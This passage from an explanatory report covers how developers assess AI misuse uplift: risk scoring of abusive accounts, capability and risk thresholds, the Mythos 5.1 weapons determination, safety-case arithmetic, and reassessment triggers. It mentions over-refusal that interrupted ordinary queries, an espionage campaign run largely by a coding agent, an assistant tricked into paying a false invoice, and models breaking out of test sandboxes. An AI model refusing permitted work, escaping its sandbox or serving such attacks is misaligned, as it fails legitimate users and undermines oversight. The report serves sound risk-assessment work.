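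Frequent use doesn't prove that AI helped much. Anthropic could see what people did with Claude, but not what they would have done without it. Someone who asks Claude for a program they could have downloaded in five minutes counts as much as someone who could never have obtained it without Claude.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- *Threat*, up to 35 points, for how clear the person's intent is, how skilled they are, and how they try to avoid detection
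- *Vulnerability*, up to 35 points, for how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for tools that can automate actions
- *Impact*, up to 30 points, for the actual or potential consequences

Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. If a fraudster gets 25 points for threat and 20 for vulnerability, but none for impact because Anthropic finds no sign of a victim, adding gives him 45 points instead of a zero that would make him look harmless. That suits a company deciding which accounts to investigate. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so an assessor can't use it as a probability in a risk model.

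The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards riskier uses, but say that better detection may have contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that there are always 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 riskier accounts, and that Anthropic always detects half of the low-risk ones. If it detects 25 percent of the riskier accounts in the first half of the year and 64 percent in the second, their share of the detected accounts rises from 33 to 56 percent without anyone changing their behaviour. That would be a big improvement in six months, so better detection may explain only part of the rise.

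Accounts that used Claude to move through networks scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call this the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. The finding seems partly circular, since they also say such activities carry the most weight in their scoring. They did check one possible source of circularity, the rating of technical skill, which Claude itself assigns. Leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of the accounts. This test of internal consistency is reassuring about that rating, but it doesn't show that high scorers do more harm.

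### Working out what AI contributed

One case in Anthropic's data got the maximum score of 100. In November 2025 the company reported a campaign in which spies used Claude Code, its coding agent, against government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, people chose the overall direction while the agent did much of the work, including exploring networks and deciding what to try next. A person directed the final removal of data.

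The campaign used 30 ATT&CK techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used even more. The campaign stood out because the AI linked the steps and adapted when something unexpected happened, which ATT&CK has no category for. An assessor who estimated AI's help with each technique separately could have missed most of what it added. This is another reason to test whole attacks as well as individual steps, though the evidence is only Anthropic's account of misuse of its own product.

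In Anthropic's data on misuse, Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques barely changed over the year, and that the median number per account was 16 in both halves. Activity shifted slightly from preparation towards work inside networks, as searching for user accounts rose 8.9 percent and developing tools fell 12 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues had concluded from a much weaker model that AI mainly added speed and scale. These records can't test that conclusion, because a count of techniques doesn't show whether attackers worked faster or reached more victims.

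People can disagree about what AI contributed to a crime even when they know exactly what happened. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to approve invoices, and fraudsters trick the assistant into paying a false one but do everything else without AI.

Such a case would provide little evidence about uplift in the usual sense, because the AI was the victim's weakness rather than a source of help to the fraudsters. The AI may still have been essential to the fraud. To find out, an investigator would have to ask whether the fraudsters could have got the invoice paid another way, such as by deceiving an employee. If so, the AI was not essential, even if the method they used depended on it.

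### What one company can't see

Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had caught, choosing ones with enough detail to identify the techniques. Someone who asked only two careful questions would probably not be among them, so the typical attacker may use AI for far fewer than 16 techniques.

Anthropic also can't see what people do with other companies' models, or with open-weight models on their own computers. Skilled attackers have good reason to prefer open-weight models, since nobody can ban them from using one. Anthropic may therefore have found few accounts using Claude inside a victim's network because attackers don't need AI there, because Claude refused to help, because attackers used another model, or because Anthropic failed to notice others. Each explanation would lead an assessor to a different estimate of how much AI adds to that step.

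Data on outcomes is also mostly missing. A company may see someone write a convincing false invoice without learning whether anyone paid it. In some cases there is no malicious customer to ban, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Outside records could show how much misuse a company fails to detect. Suppose police investigating invoice frauds identify 100 accounts that criminals used on the company's chatbot, and the company had already banned 20 of them. That suggests it detects about a fifth of such accounts, so if it has banned 800, there would be roughly 4,000 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because the police and the company are likely to catch the same careless people. Even a rough figure would be useful, because an assessor can't tell from the company's list of bans alone whether it has caught most of the fraudsters or very few.

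## Turning the assessment into a decision

Developers use these assessments mainly to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Some decision rules use a *capability threshold*, which requires action once a model can give a specified kind of help. Others use a *risk threshold*, which requires action once expected harm passes a specified level.

In the earlier example, AI raised one fraudster's chance of making a credible approach from 34 to 76 percent and the expected annual loss from his frauds by about $128,000. A capability rule might require safeguards if AI lets someone like him make a credible approach more than half the time, and a risk rule might require them if AI adds more than $100,000 a year to the expected loss. Both rules would require safeguards here. But if banks improved their checks and his chance of moving the money fell from 40 to 10 percent, the added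 loss would drop to $32,000. Only the capability rule would still require safeguards, because the model would be as good at impersonation as before.

Because no test of a model can supply the number of actors and attempts, most developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk.

### The thresholds in use

The table paraphrases the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

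| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. **Novel weapons:** can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | None in this policy |
| OpenAI | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering process without human intervention | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from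 a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Google DeepMind mixes the two kinds of rule by describing a capability in terms of the expected harm it would add. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's AI law.

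Two of the biological thresholds use a fixed baseline. For help given to novices, OpenAI's baseline is what the tools of 2021 could provide. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore cross such a threshold even if rival models already offer the same help.

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections at both of its weapons thresholds. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic no longer commits to following all its recommendations for the industry regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic reasons that if careful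 developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That leaves room for the argument that a release adds little risk because other companies' models are just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic requires approval from its executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk other models already pose.

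### What governments ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) combines the two approaches. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define risk levels by what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. They also have to model how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the risk again. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that follows this process for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

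In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In this voluntary guidance, NIST recommends that developers anticipate misuse, measure the risk before release, and collect information about misuse afterwards. It emphasises marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. The guidance sets no numerical limit on acceptable harm, so developers still have to choose one.

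### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

The evidence for CB-1 came largely from automated tests. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22. On another test, it met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good indicator of real-world success and plans to drop it. These tests measure the model working alone, so they can't show what a novice would achieve with it. Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model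 has crossed this threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on experts who used a version of the model without safeguards. They rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

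The experts found the model very strong at planning and reviewing literature, but it made large errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and rarely had new ideas. Users with less expertise tended not to catch its mistakes. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses prevented it from replacing scarce experts. In a step graph, this means that a required step was still out of reach. Anthropic still kept the extra restrictions on biological research that it had introduced for Mythos 5, an earlier model. It had called the CB-2 decision for that model "a much less clear judgment" than before.

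*Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that most of the case that the model falls short of CB-2 rests on failings people observed in these exercises. The exercises are slow and involve few experts, and their results don't translate easily into a pass mark. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but criticized the lack of a pass mark, asking what higher number would have changed the decision. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how close a model is to the threshold, and the developer can keep explaining away small increases.

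### Estimating what safeguards prevent

A dangerous capability adds less harm if safeguards make it hard to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate how much less. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

They compare the expected annual harm with no assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one. In each case,

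R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, which appears to be a slip.)

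In this model, safeguards work by slowing people down. If they add two weeks to a task, someone who spends six weeks with the protected assistant gets only as far as they would in four weeks with the unprotected one.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a fraud that would cost its victim $20,000. Half will give up after 4 weeks and half after 12, and safeguards double the time that everything takes. These figures are invented:

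| | No assistant | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within 4 weeks | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Chance of success within 12 weeks | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average chance | 3% | 13% | 6% |
| Expected annual harm | $60,000 | $260,000 | $120,000 |

The unprotected assistant adds $200,000 of harm and the protected one adds $60,000, so the safeguards prevent 70 percent of the increase. If the developer set a limit of $100,000 of added harm a year, it could release the assistant only with the safeguards.

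If very strong safeguards pushed the protected estimate below the 3 percent that people can achieve alone, the assessor should usually use 3 percent, since people can stop using the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts. If an unprotected assistant attracted 50 more fraudsters who were as successful as the rest, they would add $130,000 of harm that this calculation leaves out.

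They also simulated what would happen if the safeguards suddenly failed completely. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because misuse attempts take a long time. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. That depends on the example's settings, though, and one month would be far too slow for a fraud that takes only a week.

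When the inputs are uncertain, a developer can choose cautious values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf". Doubling the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage gives eight times the original estimate.

### The Berkeley proposal

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley propose a way to set risk thresholds for cyberattacks. They criticise many existing thresholds for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They want thresholds to be clear, based on evidence, practical to apply, and numerical where possible, so that a developer can tell when it is approaching one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member company has a framework covering advanced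 cyber threats, but that setting and evaluating the thresholds can be challenging.

The Berkeley researchers recommend estimating the risk with a Bayesian network, using phishing as an example. They divide AI's effect into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume. They also consider how defenders use AI against phishing, which a capability threshold would usually leave out.

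Such a threshold could work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if there is more than a 25 percent chance that its model will cause over $1 billion in extra phishing losses next year. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the model can personalise messages well enough to do this, and a 50 percent chance that email filters will fail to keep up. If the losses occur only when both happen, the chance is 20 percent, which is below the threshold.

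The developer then runs a test that 90 percent of sufficiently capable models and 20 percent of other models would pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable enough rises from 40 to 75 percent, and the chance of the losses rises to 37.5 percent. If it fails, the chance of the losses drops to about 4 percent. The developer knows before running the test which result would make it add safeguards.

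The Berkeley researchers don't propose a definitive threshold. A network can estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss, but someone still has to decide how large a chance to accept, and on whose behalf.

### Which estimate could reverse the decision

When an estimate is close to the limit, the assessor can change one input at a time and see whether the decision changes, which is a simple form of *sensitivity analysis*. The table shows this for the fraudster who adds $128,000 a year, using a limit of $100,000 and invented ranges. Changing the chances of approval or of moving the money also changes the baseline in proportion, because those steps are uncertain with or without AI.

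| Estimate with AI | Best guess | Plausible range | Added annual loss | Below the limit if under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research succeeds | 95% | 90–98% | $121,000–132,000 | 76% |
| At least one approach works | 76% | 65–85% | $108,000–144,000 | 61% |
| Company approves payment | 12% | 8–16% | $85,000–171,000 | 9.4% |
| Money moves in time | 40% | 36–44% | $115,000–141,000 | 31% |
| Attempts per year | 200 | 150–300 | $93,000–197,000 | 160 |

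Only the approval rate or the number of attempts could reverse the decision on its own. No plausible result from another test of how well the model writes would change the decision, though that test might be the easiest to run. It would be more useful to ask companies to take part in an authorised exercise with false invoices, or to look for better records of how many attempts fraudsters make. If both are possible, the assessor should consider which is cheaper, how likely each is to change the decision, and whether the results would arrive in time.

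Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that would reverse the decision. If the approach worked only 65 percent of the time and the money moved in time in only 36 percent of cases, the added loss would be about $97,000, which would reverse the decision, though neither change would do so alone. Assessors should also try a few combinations, especially of estimates that could be wrong for the same reason.

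### When nobody can rule out uplift

Sometimes a developer has to decide before any available test can settle the question. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and added monitoring and isolated test environments. By September it had classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them.

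Waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for longer. Acting early matters most when a mistake can't be reversed, as with an open-weight release. Acting early also gives developers less reason to test weakly, since a developer that hasn't looked hard for a capability can't rule it out.

Acting early also has drawbacks, mostly for people doing legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, its safeguards interrupted about 5 percent of ordinary queries (thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then had about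 55 percent fewer blocks overall than its predecessor, with safeguards that Anthropic considers just as robust. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks did little to prevent misuse.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Fable passes blocked biology and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, and vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to a Fable that interrupts 5 percent of queries was having no Fable, rather than having a more precise one.

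A rough way to compare the two kinds of error is to divide the cost of a safeguard by the harm it would prevent if the model had the dangerous capability. If a safeguard costs legitimate users $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion in harm, it is worth having when the chance that the model has the capability is above 1 percent.

"We cannot rule it out" could mean a 1 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. If the possible catastrophe is large enough, almost any chance of it would justify almost any safeguard, and a developer could never release anything. Precaution can also reduce the incentive to learn more. Anthropic says that when the necessary safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

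Acting on suspicion is most justified when the measures impose little burden or are easy to reverse, such as tighter internal security or a delay of a few weeks. For a burdensome, long-lasting restriction, a developer should also give a rough probability and say what result would lead it to lift the restriction. Developers should withhold open weights by default when they suspect a risk, because a release can't be undone.

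### What to report

A reader should be able to see how the assessor reached the decision and what could be wrong with it. For the invoice fraud, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One former accounts clerk, companies with 50 to 250 employees, unrecovered losses over a year |
| Comparison | Search engine and open-weight models available on December 1, 2026, with a second estimate for no AI |
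| Step graph | Research, then a written or voice approach, then approval, then moving the money |
| Source of each number | Approach from a trial with 130 people, approval from an expert panel, recovery rate from bank records |
| Dissent | Two of nine experts think companies would approve fewer than 5 percent of believable requests |
| Omitted routes | Invoices sent by post, help from an employee of the victim |
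| Model version | Exact model and date, safeguards on or off, tools and computing budget |
| Decision | Limit used, range of results, and the estimates that could reverse it |

The source of each number matters because a measured result and a guess look the same once an assessor has multiplied them. Dissenting ratings need their own entry because a reader who sees only the median can't ask about them. For example, the chemist who rated Mythos 5.1 at 0 may have made a mistake or may have tried something the others didn't. The model version is also easy to get wrong. Anthropic ran several of its tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, because the safeguarded version would have refused some tasks.

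Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and to try to explain each one briefly. This is good practice for any assessment that must keep part of a pathway secret, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

### When to assess again

Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Each release comes with a system card, so the baseline for that comparison moves forward with every model. The regular reports therefore also need a comparison with a fixed point in the past.

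A calendar isn't enough, because the risk can change when the model hasn't. An assessor should look again when:

- the model gets new tools, a larger computing budget or a much lower price
- the developer loosens its safeguards, or someone finds a reliable way around them
- a new open-weight model changes what the actor could do without the assessed system
- a benchmark used as an indicator reaches its ceiling
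- an incident reveals a route that is missing from the graph
- banks, companies or other defenders change their checks
- the developer rewrites the threshold, as Anthropic (2026) did in May for novel weapons

The sensitivity analysis can supply more precise triggers. In the invoice fraud, new evidence that companies approve fewer than 9.4 percent of believable requests, or that the fraudster makes fewer than 160 attempts a year, would bring the estimated added loss below the limit. The developer should then reconsider whether it still needs the safeguards. If it had decided to release the model without them because the estimate was just under the limit, it would need similar figures for when the estimate would rise above the limit, and someone responsible for watching them.
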